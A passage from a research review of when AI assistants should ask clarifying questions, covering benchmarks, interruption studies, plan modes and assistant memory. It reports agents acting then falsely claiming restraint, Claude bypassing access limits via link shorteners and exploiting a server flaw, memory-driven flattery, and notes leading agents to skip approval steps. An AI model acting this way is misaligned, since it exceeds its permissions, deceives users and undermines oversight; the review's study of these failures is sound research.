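*Knowing but Not Showing* also tested the models with Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. With the passages, average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, but the models asked for clarification less often. On ambiguous questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of asking fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, and Haiku's from 4.9% to 2.4%. These numbers are small, and Sonnet's drop was from about 13 questions to two. Haiku's rate on clear questions fell further, from 5.4% to 0.5%, which is an improvement.

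The models' judgements changed less consistently. With the passages, GPT-4o called 62% of ambiguous questions ambiguous, down from 80%, but it also called fewer clear questions ambiguous, 36% instead of 62%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by contrast, recognised more of the ambiguous questions when it had the passages. The paper suggests that models often treat supporting text as a sign that a question is answerable, without checking whether the question still has several answers.

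Assistants that can read a user's mailbox and calendar have far more context than this, and of a different kind. A passage about the 1982 film lets the model answer "Who played Annie?" without showing which film the user had in mind. A record of nine nights at King's Cross, however, is evidence of what a user means by "my usual hotel", so an assistant that has seen it should ask less often. Context is dangerous when it makes an action possible without settling what the user wants. If the calendar shows a London conference in October, the assistant could book a room for those dates even if the user was thinking of a November event that isn't in the calendar yet.

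More context can also lead to more questions. When Claude Opus 4.6 could explore the database in HiL-Bench, it asked about 61% of the gaps, compared with 11% when it saw only the task description. One database had seven columns with similar names for a school's rating, and an agent can't know to ask which one the user means until it has seen them. The newest models in the flight-reservation tests asked whenever the search showed two matching passengers, and almost never when it hid one of them. Context seems to make assistants more likely to ask when it shows several possible answers, and less likely when it shows only one.

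### Knowing when not to act

Sometimes an agent should not act, whether or not asking a question would help. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. In one task of each pair, the agent has what it needs and should act. The other task differs in a single detail, such as a missing value, a broken tool or two conflicting records, and the agent should refuse or ask. As in EpiSEM-Bench, an agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so one that chooses at random can expect to pass at most 25% of pairs.

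The 17 models include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are newer than those in the other benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 59.5% of pairs, Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%, and GPT-5.5 passed 52.5%. Gemini was right on 91% of the tasks that called for action and 65% of those that called for restraint. Opus 4.7 was right on 77% and 79%, and was the only model that did better on restraint than on action. On the pairs that involved an ambiguous action, which are the closest to the London hotel example, Gemini and GPT-5.5 each passed a third and Opus 4.7 passed half.

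Agents did best when they lacked a suitable tool and worst when two pieces of evidence conflicted. In tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, it had already appeared in a tool result in 74% of the failed runs.

The models were also no more careful when more was at stake. On average, they held back correctly in 59% of tasks involving an action that would change something, such as sending an email, and in 62% of tasks that only called for a report. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 2.6% of runs, an agent took the action and then falsely told the user it had held back.

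Newer versions have not always been better. Across generations, Claude models improved at holding back by 13 points and Gemini models by 22, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting but worse at holding back. All the models in these benchmarks now have successors, and evidence on the models of late 2026 is mixed. They asked reliably in the flight-reservation tests when both matches were visible, but GPT-6.1 Sol's many questions on the largest set of planning tasks were poorly targeted.

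### Asking in real use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how often an agent asks questions when people use it for their own work. It covers about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted more often as tasks became more complex, but their rate rose more slowly. On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

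An agent with good judgment would stop to ask more often on hard tasks, but hard tasks may also be longer and so have more points at which to stop. Anthropic warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking needless questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect how often it stops. The benchmark researchers marked which requests needed a question, but nobody did so for this study, so its results don't distinguish good questions from bad ones.

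The reasons for stopping are more revealing. Claude itself sorted them, because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions.

| Why Claude stopped | Share (%) | Why users interrupted | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35 | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32 |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21 | Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17 |
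| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13 | They had enough help to go on alone | 7 |
| To request credentials or access | 12 | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7 |
| To get approval before acting | 11 | They changed their requirements | 5 |

Benchmarks mostly test vague or incomplete requests, which account for only about one in eight of Claude's stops. Claude stopped far more often to offer a choice between approaches, which the benchmarks hardly test. In the largest group of interruptions, users stepped in to supply something Claude lacked. Many of these are probably cases where Claude should have asked, but others are ordinary mistakes that no question would have prevented.

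Users' habits also affect these figures. People who had used Claude for about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Experienced users also let Claude act without step-by-step approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking every action to watching and stepping in when needed. An agent that fails to ask therefore has more time to go wrong before anyone notices.

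About one stop in eight was a request for credentials or access. An agent should make such a request when it meets a barrier it has no permission to cross, but it doesn't always do so. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping. It accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its page-fetching tool. In other cases it submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

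Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the break-ins it had reported earlier in the year. As individual examples, they don't show how often Claude bypasses a barrier when it should ask. But they involve a gap that most of the benchmarks leave out, in which the agent knows what the user wants and lacks only permission. A model trained to finish tasks may treat the missing permission as another technical obstacle.

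### Do simulated users make asking look better than it is?

A language model played the user in Ambig-SWE, HiL-Bench, LHAW and ClarifyMT-Bench. In the first three, it had the missing information and supplied it whenever the agent asked the right question. Real users may not know the answer, misunderstand the question, or be unavailable. Ambig-SWE acknowledges that its simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one.

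The simulated user in Ambig-SWE knew which files to change, which someone reporting a bug often wouldn't. This mattered little for Sonnet 4, which obtained the file locations in only 12% of cases. It fixed 67% of those bugs and 61% of the rest, so even if the file locations caused the whole difference, they added less than one point to its overall score. DeepSeek-V2 depended on them much more, fixing 13% of bugs with the locations and 5% without.

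Willingness to answer probably matters more. In the planning sessions described earlier, real participants often rejected a wrong plan without supplying the fact needed to fix it, but a simulated user seldom did this. The participants were reacting to a proposal, though, and might have shared more if the agent had asked them directly. ClarifyMT-Bench includes users who are vague or refuse to answer, but it scores only the decision to ask, so it can't be used to measure how much a vague answer helps.

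The choice of tasks also inflates the benefit of asking. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if models almost always failed it without asking. In half of the incomplete versions of LHAW's tool tasks, agents always failed without the missing information. Such gaps may be much rarer in everyday requests. If one request in ten had such a gap, and asking about the others gained nothing, the average benefit would be about a tenth as large. An assistant that couldn't tell which requests had the gap would still question every user.

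Simulated users can also make asking look less useful than it is. The Llama model in HiL-Bench dismissed any question that didn't target a planned gap, whereas a colleague might guess what a clumsy question was meant to find out and supply the missing fact. A person can also volunteer something the agent didn't ask about. To measure the net effect, researchers would have to run the same incomplete tasks with the people who wrote the original requests, and record whether each task succeeded and how long those people spent answering.

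## When during a task should an assistant ask, and in what form?

Most of the tests so far recorded whether an agent asked, but not whether it asked in time. Suppose an agent books trains, a hotel and a restaurant in London, then asks which of two conferences the user meant. The answer is as informative as it would have been at the start, but the agent can't use it without undoing most of its work.

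### Answers lose value as the work goes on

Gulati and colleagues describe this loss with a simple model. An agent's commitment, C(t), is the share of its steps up to time t that depend on the missing information. If an answer would have been worth VOI(0) before the first step, its value at time t has an upper limit:

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

Suppose knowing the right conference was worth 15 at the start, and the agent has since made bookings that depend on it and make up 60% of the job. The answer is now worth at most 15 × 0.4 = 6. This example treats commitment, C(t), as a share of the whole job. The paper treats it as a share of only the steps taken so far, so if the first step depended on the answer, commitment would already be 1 and the answer would be worth zero.

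The limit also assumes that the agent can't undo anything. If the user can cancel the room for free, a late answer keeps more of its value. But a late correction can also do damage. In one office task, agents learned halfway through that a budget report should give its figures in thousands. Some made rounding errors when converting the numbers and scored lower than agents that never learned of the rule.

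The model predicts that the latest useful time to ask depends on what information is missing. A missing goal affects almost every later step, so an answer about it should lose value quickly. A missing input, such as which database to use, affects only the steps that need the data, so the value of an answer about it should fall more evenly.

### Supplying the answer at different points

To test these predictions, Gulati and colleagues took 84 incomplete tasks from LHAW and switched off the agents' ability to ask. They then supplied the missing information in a user message, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message arrived after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the steps the same model took with complete instructions. They ran four models from late 2025 more than 6,000 times in total on three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas (short tasks with software tools), TheAgentCompany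 (simulated office work) and SWE-Bench Pro (code repairs). One model ran only on MCP-Atlas.

The table shows the chance of at least one success in three attempts.

| Missing information | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Complete instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas: goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas: input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
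| SWE-Bench Pro: goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On MCP-Atlas, an agent that learned the goal 10% of the way through a task did almost as well as one that knew it from the start. Learning the goal at 30% kept only a quarter of the benefit, and learning it at 70% didn't help. In one task, the user wanted data in a form suitable for a spreadsheet, but all three models described chose JSON, which is meant for programs. When the correction came at 50%, two of them had to discard three to five steps. By 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

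Gulati and colleagues conclude that an answer about an input stays useful until about halfway through a task, but the figures support this only weakly. At 30% and 50% of the way through, the answer raised success by 0.03, about an eighth of the 0.24 gain at the start. An answer about the goal kept a quarter of its initial benefit at 30% and a tenth at 50%, so on this benchmark the two kinds of answer lost value at a similar rate.

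Late answers helped agents on SWE-Bench Pro, which contradicts another claim in the paper's abstract, that an answer of any kind after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than no answer. Agents that learned of a constraint 90% of the way through succeeded at a rate of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for agents that never learned of it, and late answers about goals and inputs also helped. Late answers may work better for code because an agent can rewrite it. The results also somewhat overstate the benefit of late answers, because a few of the benchmark's tasks take a fully informed agent only one step, and in those tasks all five messages arrived at that step.

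Each row of the table covers only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so the drop to 0.25 for the latest inputs on MCP-Atlas amounts to about two combinations. Answers about goals or constraints produced the only statistically significant benefits, and only when they came by the 30% mark in tasks where lacking that information was bound to cause failure. On TheAgentCompany, agents failed most tasks even with complete instructions, and learning the goal made no clear difference at any point.

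### When models chose to ask

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany in which three of the models could ask questions at any point. They warned the models in the prompt that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

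The paper concludes that no model asked at the best time. But its estimate of the best time to ask about goals comes mainly from MCP-Atlas, and learning the goal early had no measurable benefit on TheAgentCompany itself. The paper also labels GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", but every task was incomplete, so asking in half of them isn't obviously too much. The timing is still odd, because the models had the warning from the first step, yet 72% of the first questions came between a quarter and halfway through.

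### Why asking at once can also be wrong

If an answer only loses value as the task goes on, an agent should apparently ask before it does anything else. But the experiment was almost bound to show this, because the agents received correct answers with no effort from the user. Gulati and colleagues note that an agent that asks very early may ask about something it would have found in material it hasn't read yet. For example, if the calendar shows which conference the user means in 70% of cases, an assistant that asks before opening it will bother the user needlessly in those cases.

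Reading first also commits the agent to little. Opening the calendar makes sense whichever conference the user means, so the agent won't have to undo it. On TheAgentCompany, none of the steps taken before the 10% mark were wasted, since tasks tend to begin with steps the agent would take anyway, such as opening a browser. The short tasks in MCP-Atlas leave less room for such steps, and 38% of the steps before the first message did not appear in the fully informed runs, though that figure counts useful exploration as waste.

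Some questions, such as which of the seven rating columns in HiL-Bench the user meant, only become possible after a look round.

The percentage of the task completed is a poor guide to when to ask if the assistant doesn't know how long the task will take. A more practical deadline is the first step that depends on the answer and would be hard to undo. For the London trip, the assistant can read the calendar, booking history and travel policy, compare rooms, and then ask about the extra night before it pays.

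### Interrupting the user

The best moment for the agent to ask may be a bad one for the user, who has probably turned to other work. Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), in *If Not Now, When?*, interrupted 16 students as they edited text, summarised videos and searched the web. A news item filled the screen, and the student had to choose a headline for it. Another group had already watched recordings of such tasks and marked where one step ended and the next began. The researchers used those marks to predict good moments to interrupt, such as just after a correction, and bad ones, such as halfway through typing it.

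Annoyance was 56% higher and frustration 49% higher at the predicted worst moments than at the predicted best moments. Timing did not significantly affect how long the tasks took. Part of the difference in annoyance may come from the video task, where a badly timed news item covered the film the student was trying to watch. The predicted best moments were not significantly less annoying than random ones.

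Interruptions can be unpleasant even when they don't harm the work. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had 48 people, mostly students, answer emails as the personnel manager of an invented company while a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them every two minutes. Not counting the time spent on interruptions, they finished in about 20.5 minutes, compared with 22.8 when nobody disturbed them. When interrupted, they wrote slightly shorter emails and made no more errors, but their stress ratings rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale, and they reported more frustration and effort.

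The supervisor's questions about personnel matters were no less disruptive than those about hot dogs for the company party. An assistant therefore can't assume that a question won't disrupt the user just because it concerns their project. However, the supervisor's questions didn't help the person answering them, and people may mind a question less if it prevents a wrong booking.

In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) measured how long people took to pick up their work after each interruption, which Mark and colleagues did not. They logged the computers of 27 Microsoft employees for two weeks. After an email alert, people spent an average of 9.5 minutes away from their earlier work. Those who had responded at once then took another 16.5 minutes to get fully back into it. For instant messages, the figures were 8 and 11 minutes. The alert didn't cause all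 of that delay, because people used the break to look at other messages and programs. People went back sooner to windows that had stayed visible on the screen.

Judging by these figures, how much a question disrupts the user seems to depend heavily on where it appears. A user who is watching the agent can answer in seconds without leaving the window. The same question sent by email may draw them into other things for half an hour. If the user is busy, the agent can hold the question until they finish what they are doing and meanwhile work on the parts of the task that don't depend on the answer.

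Evidence from programming only roughly fits the idea that an assistant should interrupt between pieces of work. In the experiment by Pu and colleagues, that was the most effective time to step in. Kuo and colleagues observed developers who sometimes gave their editor's AI an ambiguous instruction, and the AI responded by offering guidance. The developers accepted 46% of these 35 offers, dismissed 23% and ignored the rest. That acceptance rate is close to the rate for offers made after a finished change, even though the developers were in the middle of something. They may have tolerated the interruption because they had just turned to the AI themselves.

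### Open questions, choices and batches

An assistant can put the same gap to the user in several ways:

| Form | In the London case | What the user has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | "Where would you like to stay?" | Write an answer | The answer may be vague |
| A few choices | "King's Cross, the hotel by the venue, or somewhere else?" | Pick one | The list may steer the user |
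| Batch | Hotel, extra night and type of rate in one message | Answer several questions at one sitting | Some may prove unnecessary |
| Plan for approval | The whole itinerary, before any booking | Read it, edit it and approve | It covers only the gaps the agent foresaw |
| Stated assumption | "I booked two nights. You can cancel until Friday." | Nothing, if the assumption is right | The user may not read it |

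Closed questions are quicker to answer than open ones. *ProCompNav* (2026), a study of agents that must find a particular object from an ambiguous description, tested both kinds with 20 people. They took a median of 2.7 seconds to answer a yes/no question and 9.3 seconds for an open one, and all 20 preferred yes/no. Their open answers were also short. Of the Korean-language responses, 89% had three words or fewer, while the simulated users in the main experiments wrote at length.

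But a yes/no answer rules out fewer options than a clear answer to an open question. An assistant choosing among eight equally likely hotels needs three yes/no questions, which take about eight seconds of the user's time, only slightly less than one open question that gets a clear reply. With 16 hotels it needs four, and the open question is quicker. These estimates leave out the wait between questions, which adds more time to a longer series.

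A short list of choices is a compromise, provided the user can reject all of them. *Ask Before You Optimize* (2026) sets up two versions of such a list for an agent that gathers facts before formulating an optimisation problem. In one, the simulated user must pick the closest of three options, even if none is right. In the other, a fixed fourth option lets the user write a correction. Without that option, an assistant that leaves the right hotel off its list gets a definite but wrong answer.

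In a second study in *ProCompNav*, 14 of 20 people preferred to get questions together and six preferred them spread out. Batching interrupts the user once instead of several times, but it suits only questions that don't depend on each other's answers. For example, if the user replies that they will follow the conference online, the questions about hotel rates and extra nights are unnecessary.

The user also has to be able to answer the question. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that, to help with software tasks, questions need to seek information that affects the result and that the user can realistically supply. The forum administrator who couldn't code, for example, could describe what went wrong with the attachments but not say which part of the program to change. A small model trained on both criteria matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. The model could ask questions in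 only one round, so this finding provides little evidence about follow-up questions.

### Answering a question can lower the user's guard

Good questions can have an unwelcome side effect. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people faced everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or planning a night in New York. Half first answered two clarifying questions, each with two options. Everyone then received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task.

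Users who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the recommendations, asked for fewer changes, and more often accepted faulty ones unchanged. The effect was strongest when the fault was closely related to something the assistant had asked about. In the smart lock task, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week, and the assistant could ask whether users wanted to install it themselves. Users were more likely to accept a recommendation that respected that preference but missed the deadline than one with a mistake in a part of the decision that no question had covered.

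The recommendations also took the users' answers into account, so Zheng and colleagues can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the better fit. Either way, the user's satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a question improved the outcome. An assistant that has asked about the extra night should still show the price limit and the cancellation terms, because the user may now be less inclined to look for them.

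### Plans and permission prompts

When a task has many steps, the assistant can collect its decisions in a plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, Claude reads files without changing anything and then writes a plan, which the user can edit before approving it. This order suits the commitment model because the assistant explores first and the user sees its assumptions before any step depends on them. Planning takes extra time, and Anthropic's *Best practices* advises users to skip it for small, clear jobs such as fixing a typo. A plan also can't include gaps that the assistant discovers only during the work.

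Anthropic introduced plan mode partly because users stop paying attention when an agent asks permission for every action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. This difference doesn't by itself show that users approve prompts carelessly, since most prompts concern harmless commands and a plan contains more to disagree with.

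In a controlled coding study with 1,053 paid testers, one permission prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so developers may be more careful with their own projects. But a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts altogether.

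If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, users as attentive as these testers would have to read about 7,400 prompts for each dangerous command they stopped, or 20,000 at the 5% rate. Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

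Users respond to a permission prompt by checking the agent's work, but they answer a clarifying question with something only they know. An automatic check can detect a command that would wipe a database, but not whether the user wants to arrive the night before. The test therefore doesn't show that people answer clarifying questions carelessly. It is more relevant to stated assumptions, which also depend on the user spotting a mistake among many routine messages.

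In the earlier example, where the room was refundable and the assistant was 80% sure of the hotel, booking first and stating the assumption was better than asking, but only if the user was likely to notice a mistake. If users noticed a wrong assumption as rarely as the testers caught a dangerous command, an answer would be worth about 2.6 times the trouble of asking for it, and the assistant should ask before it books. An assistant that relies on the user to object should therefore put the assumption and the deadline for changing it in the first line of its message, not in the middle of a report on everything else it has done.

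## When does remembering the user help, and when does it mislead?

An assistant that remembers a user's answer doesn't have to ask for it again. If the user once said they like to arrive in London the evening before a conference, the assistant can book the extra night next time without interrupting them. But if the user has since moved to a town half an hour from the venue, the assistant may book a night they no longer need.

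### From a remark to a line in the prompt

Assistant memory usually works in three steps, and each can go wrong. First, a language model condenses conversations into short notes about the user. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatGPT as doing this turn by turn and Claude as doing it at the end of a session. If the user once asked for a quiet room because they were giving a talk the next morning, the note "prefers a quiet room" turns that one request into a lasting preference. On a shared account, the model may record a partner's request for a cot as the user's own.

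Next, the system chooses which notes to use for a new request. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, describe the usual method. An embedding model converts the request and every note into vectors, which are lists of numbers arranged so that texts on related subjects point in similar directions. The system scores each note by the cosine of the angle between its vector v and the request's vector q:

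similarity = (q · v) / (‖q‖ × ‖v‖)

The system then passes on the k notes with the highest scores. The scores don't depend on a note's age, so an outdated note can outrank its replacement. The system also passes on k notes even when none is relevant. And a note can share a subject with the request without being a reason to act. For example, "stays in hostels with university friends" would probably score well against a request for a conference hotel.

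Finally, the system adds the selected notes to the model's input. Many assistants skip the selection and add every stored note. Either way, the model receives the notes as ordinary text and has to determine how much weight to give each one.

### What users gain

*MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without memory as they helped 100 simulated users solve problems in mathematics, logic, medicine and general knowledge. Each user had three preferences about how to work together, such as seeing several options with their trade-offs, and corrected the agent whenever it ignored one. After every session, the agents with memory wrote down what they had learned. When a Llama model had memory, its users solved 46.4% of their problems, compared with 41.8% without it, and corrected the model 1.96 times per session instead of 2.98. Most of the drop in corrections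 came within the first five sessions.

The simulated users learned nothing from a correct explanation in the wrong style, which probably exaggerates memory's effect on the number of problems solved. The fall in corrections is more convincing, and it depended on what the agent stored. The researchers' own system, which kept notes on how to help, did better on every measure than Mem0, a widely used memory system that tended to keep facts from the discussion. A small Qwen model solved slightly fewer problems with memory than without, until the researchers trained it to write better notes.

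They also ran a study with 19 people, who took on a set of preferences and worked through three sessions. In the third session, the median conversation with memory took 6 turns on coding tasks and 4 on mixed tasks, compared with 10 and 8 without memory. On the mixed tasks, the two agents already differed by two turns in the first session, before memory could have helped. Participants found that preferences carried over less well between different kinds of task, and that restating a preference worked better than relying on memory. In *M2HRI* (2026), a small comparison of robots with and without memory, people rated those with memory as much more aware of their preferences and somewhat more natural to talk to.

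Giving an assistant more memory does not necessarily make users more satisfied. *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) had 40 people talk to an AI diary companion over four months, and randomly assigned each session one of seven memory set-ups. All seven included a summary of earlier conversations, and six added varying amounts of the original text. Depending on the set-up, the companion could answer between 19.7% and 70.1% of standard memory questions, but average satisfaction hardly changed. Adding the original text to a summary therefore had no measurable effect on satisfaction, though the study can't show whether the summary itself helped.

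One reason is that memory seldom came up, in only about 1.4% of the users' messages. In the 48 sessions where users referred to something from before, they were about half a standard deviation more satisfied if the reply drew on it. The companion often failed to do so even with the full history. When one user planned to relax with the music it had recommended, it wished her a peaceful moment but named no music, although it could list the artists when the researchers asked directly. With the full history, it answered 79% of direct questions about such moments but showed that it remembered them in only 22% of its natural replies.

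Memory systems seem especially poor at retrieving the facts an assistant needs to decide when to ask. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tests whether assistants learn how a user wants to interact, for example whether they welcome unprompted messages at work. With three retrieval-based memory systems, the assistant identified the right preference about half the time, no more often than it did without memory. The systems retrieved which tasks the user had done, with whom and when, but rarely what the user had said about being consulted. In one case, all four systems in the study had stored the user's objection, but only the one that kept its notes in a file showed it to the assistant. A user who has already said "don't check with me about rooms under £150" could get the same question again.

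### Facts that don't belong in the answer

Over-personalization means using personal information where it is irrelevant, repetitive, stale or unwelcome. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured it with 1,700 questions about 20 users, whose histories came from long written dialogues. The study combined six models with four memory systems and compared each pair with the same model without memory. Adding memory lowered scores by 26% to 61%. The table shows scores for GPT-4o-mini, an old model, with no memory, with simple retrieval and with MemU, which builds a summary of the user. Higher scores are better.

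| What the question tested | No memory | Simple retrieval | MemU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the user's life out of an unrelated question | 99.9 | 77.6 | 38.0 |
| The same, when the question only looks related | 99.6 | 59.0 | 37.4 |
| Varying answers to different questions | 71.9 | 63.3 | 54.0 |
| Correcting a false statement | 81.0 | 38.6 | 37.8 |
| Not siding with the user in a moral dispute | 83.4 | 43.4 | 47.6 |
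| Rejecting an invented memory | 68.5 | 26.8 | 22.3 |

The first two rows overstate the damage, because an assistant without memory has no personal facts to bring up, so it can hardly fail. The rows on false statements and moral disputes are fairer, because an assistant can flatter the user with or without memory. Hu and colleagues found that the memory systems returned notes even for questions unrelated to the user's history. They also found that, after adjusting for length, the models gave the notes more than twice as much attention (internal weight) as the user's question. Oddly, Mem0 lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 44%, yet scored only about 6 out of 100 on a separate test of recall. Either the researchers' set-up didn't suit Mem0, or memory can distract an assistant even when it provides little useful information.

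In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) sort preferences by how they should affect a particular answer. The assistant should ignore some preferences. Others should support the answer by adding a suggestion or two to the general ones, and a few should dominate it, so that every suggestion fits them. For example, if a user who loves strong rhythms asks for music to fall asleep to, the assistant should ignore that preference. The table shows how often people and models chose correctly when given one preference and one request.

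| | Ignore (%) | Support (%) | Dominate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86 | 100 | 98 |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 58 | 82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28 | 34 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38 | 78 | 82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 84 | 24 |

The models did this badly even though the prompt told them to judge whether each preference applied. With several preferences at once, people got all of them right 73% of the time, and no model did so more than 6% of the time. Feng and colleagues argue that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences, but the smallest model in the table was the worst. The models are also at least a year old.

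### Preferences that have lapsed

A relevant note may be out of date. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used real social-media activity to build 200 synthetic users with 30 days of history each. Of the 1,554 interests it traced, users kept returning to 77%, while 13% faded, 8% were new and growing, and about 1% were brief spikes. The analysis covered only interests with sustained activity, so it probably undercounts one-off choices. A month is also too short to show how long a habit such as a favourite hotel lasts.

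The researchers then asked questions after a short-term interest had expired. With Mem0, GPT-5.5 relied on the outdated interest in 51.4% of cases, and kept making suggestions about a cruise or a car shipment that the user had finished planning. The figure was 25.7% when GPT-5.5 instead kept a running profile that it could edit. Agents that searched the full records themselves still used the old interest in 37–40% of cases. They could find the evidence but didn't work out that it no longer applied.

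A short profile also changes what the model focuses on, sometimes for the worse. Jiang and colleagues compared profiles with the full history, which was roughly 100 times as long. On ordinary personalized questions, both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did better with the profile. On tests of restraint, where the right answer left personal matters out, GPT-5.5's score fell from 75.4% to 71.0% with a profile, while Gemini's rose from 57.0% to 69.9%. With the full history, Gemini had tended to bring up distressing events it had just read about. Both models scored higher on restraint with a profile written by GPT-5.5 than with one written by Gemini, so the difference between the models can't come only from what each wrote in its profile. A memory system tested with one model may therefore behave differently with another.

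### Flattery from stored beliefs

A stored note about a user's beliefs can make an assistant sycophantic, meaning it tells users what they want to hear. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote 200 questions that called for a neutral answer and paired each with notes about the user's opinions or identity. They also wrote 200 questions about one part of the user's life, paired with irrelevant notes from another part, and 100 questions for which the notes were useful. They tested 18 models with all the notes in the prompt. The table shows failure rates for four of the models.

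| Model | Used an unrelated note (%) | Flattered the user (%) | Missed a useful note (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 59 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | 88 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 88 | 53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 100 | 4 |
| Median of all 18 | 53 | 98 | 17 |

These rates are higher than a user would see in everyday use. The researchers used a search procedure to find notes and questions that tripped models up, and in the first two columns a model failed a question if any one of three answers was bad. If the answers were independent, a model that went wrong 22% of the time would still fail 53% of questions. But on the same assumption, the median for flattery implies a rate of about 72% per answer, which is high even for hard cases. When the researchers shuffled the notes between questions, failures fell to between a half and a twelfth of their earlier level, so the failures depended on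 which notes accompanied each question.

When asked about someone in a situation like the user's, models often wrongly attributed the user's traits to that person. For example, a user who is afraid of flying might ask for help with a colleague's trip and get a list of trains. This is the reverse of the shared-account problem, in which the assistant attributes someone else's traits to the user.

Zhang and colleagues reused the flattery questions with four functioning memory systems, including OpenClaw, a personal agent that people run on their own computers. Averaged over six models, the failure rate rose from 19.3% without memory to about 37.5–44.9% with it. GPT-5.1's rate also rose, but only from 2.5% to about 8%. Gemini 3 Pro, which failed every question in the original test, failed 36–44% in this one. The two studies used different judges and supplied the notes differently, so the absolute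 rates mean little and the comparison with and without memory is better evidence.

### When a memory changes an action

The same study tested whether memories changed the settings agents chose when using tools. Each of the 105 tasks required a tool call whose settings affected safety, such as whether to validate the data, keep a log, wait for approval or allow a rollback. The memories described everyday traits unrelated to the task, such as impatience or a liking for minimal effort. Averaging Zhang and colleagues' results across the six models gives a failure rate of 39% without memory and 61–76% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6's failure rate rose from 23% to 77–91%, while GPT-5.1's rose from 29% to at most 49%.

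The judge, another language model, marked many calls as failures even when no memory was used, so some of the settings were probably poor or ambiguous from the start. The increase with memory is still large. Of the four memory systems, OpenClaw had the lowest failure rate with every model.

A wrong tool call matters more than an awkward sentence because it takes effect before the user can disregard it. Suppose the assistant has a note that the user is impatient. If it mentions this in a reply about hotels, the user can ignore the remark. If the note leads it to skip the approval step and book the first prepaid room, the user may not find out until the bill arrives. Now suppose an irrelevant note affects one booking in ten. If it only adds a sentence, at a loss of 0.5 on the scale where answering a question is a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.05. If it turns a refundable room into a non-refundable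 one in the wrong place, at a loss of 50, the expected loss is 5.

People also tend to miss the effects of personalization outside the text. For *Biased or Personalized?* (Entezami and Endres, 2026), two models built 800 websites from prompts that differed only in the user's name and age. GPT-4.1 wrote about 77 lines of styling code for older users' personal sites and 100 for younger users'. DeepSeek split men's online shops into more files than women's. The researchers then watched 20 people build a personal website with their own ChatGPT accounts. Thirteen noticed that ChatGPT had tailored the content to them, but nobody mentioned the design or code structure. The first experiment put the personal details in the prompt rather than in memory, but a stored note also reaches the model as text.

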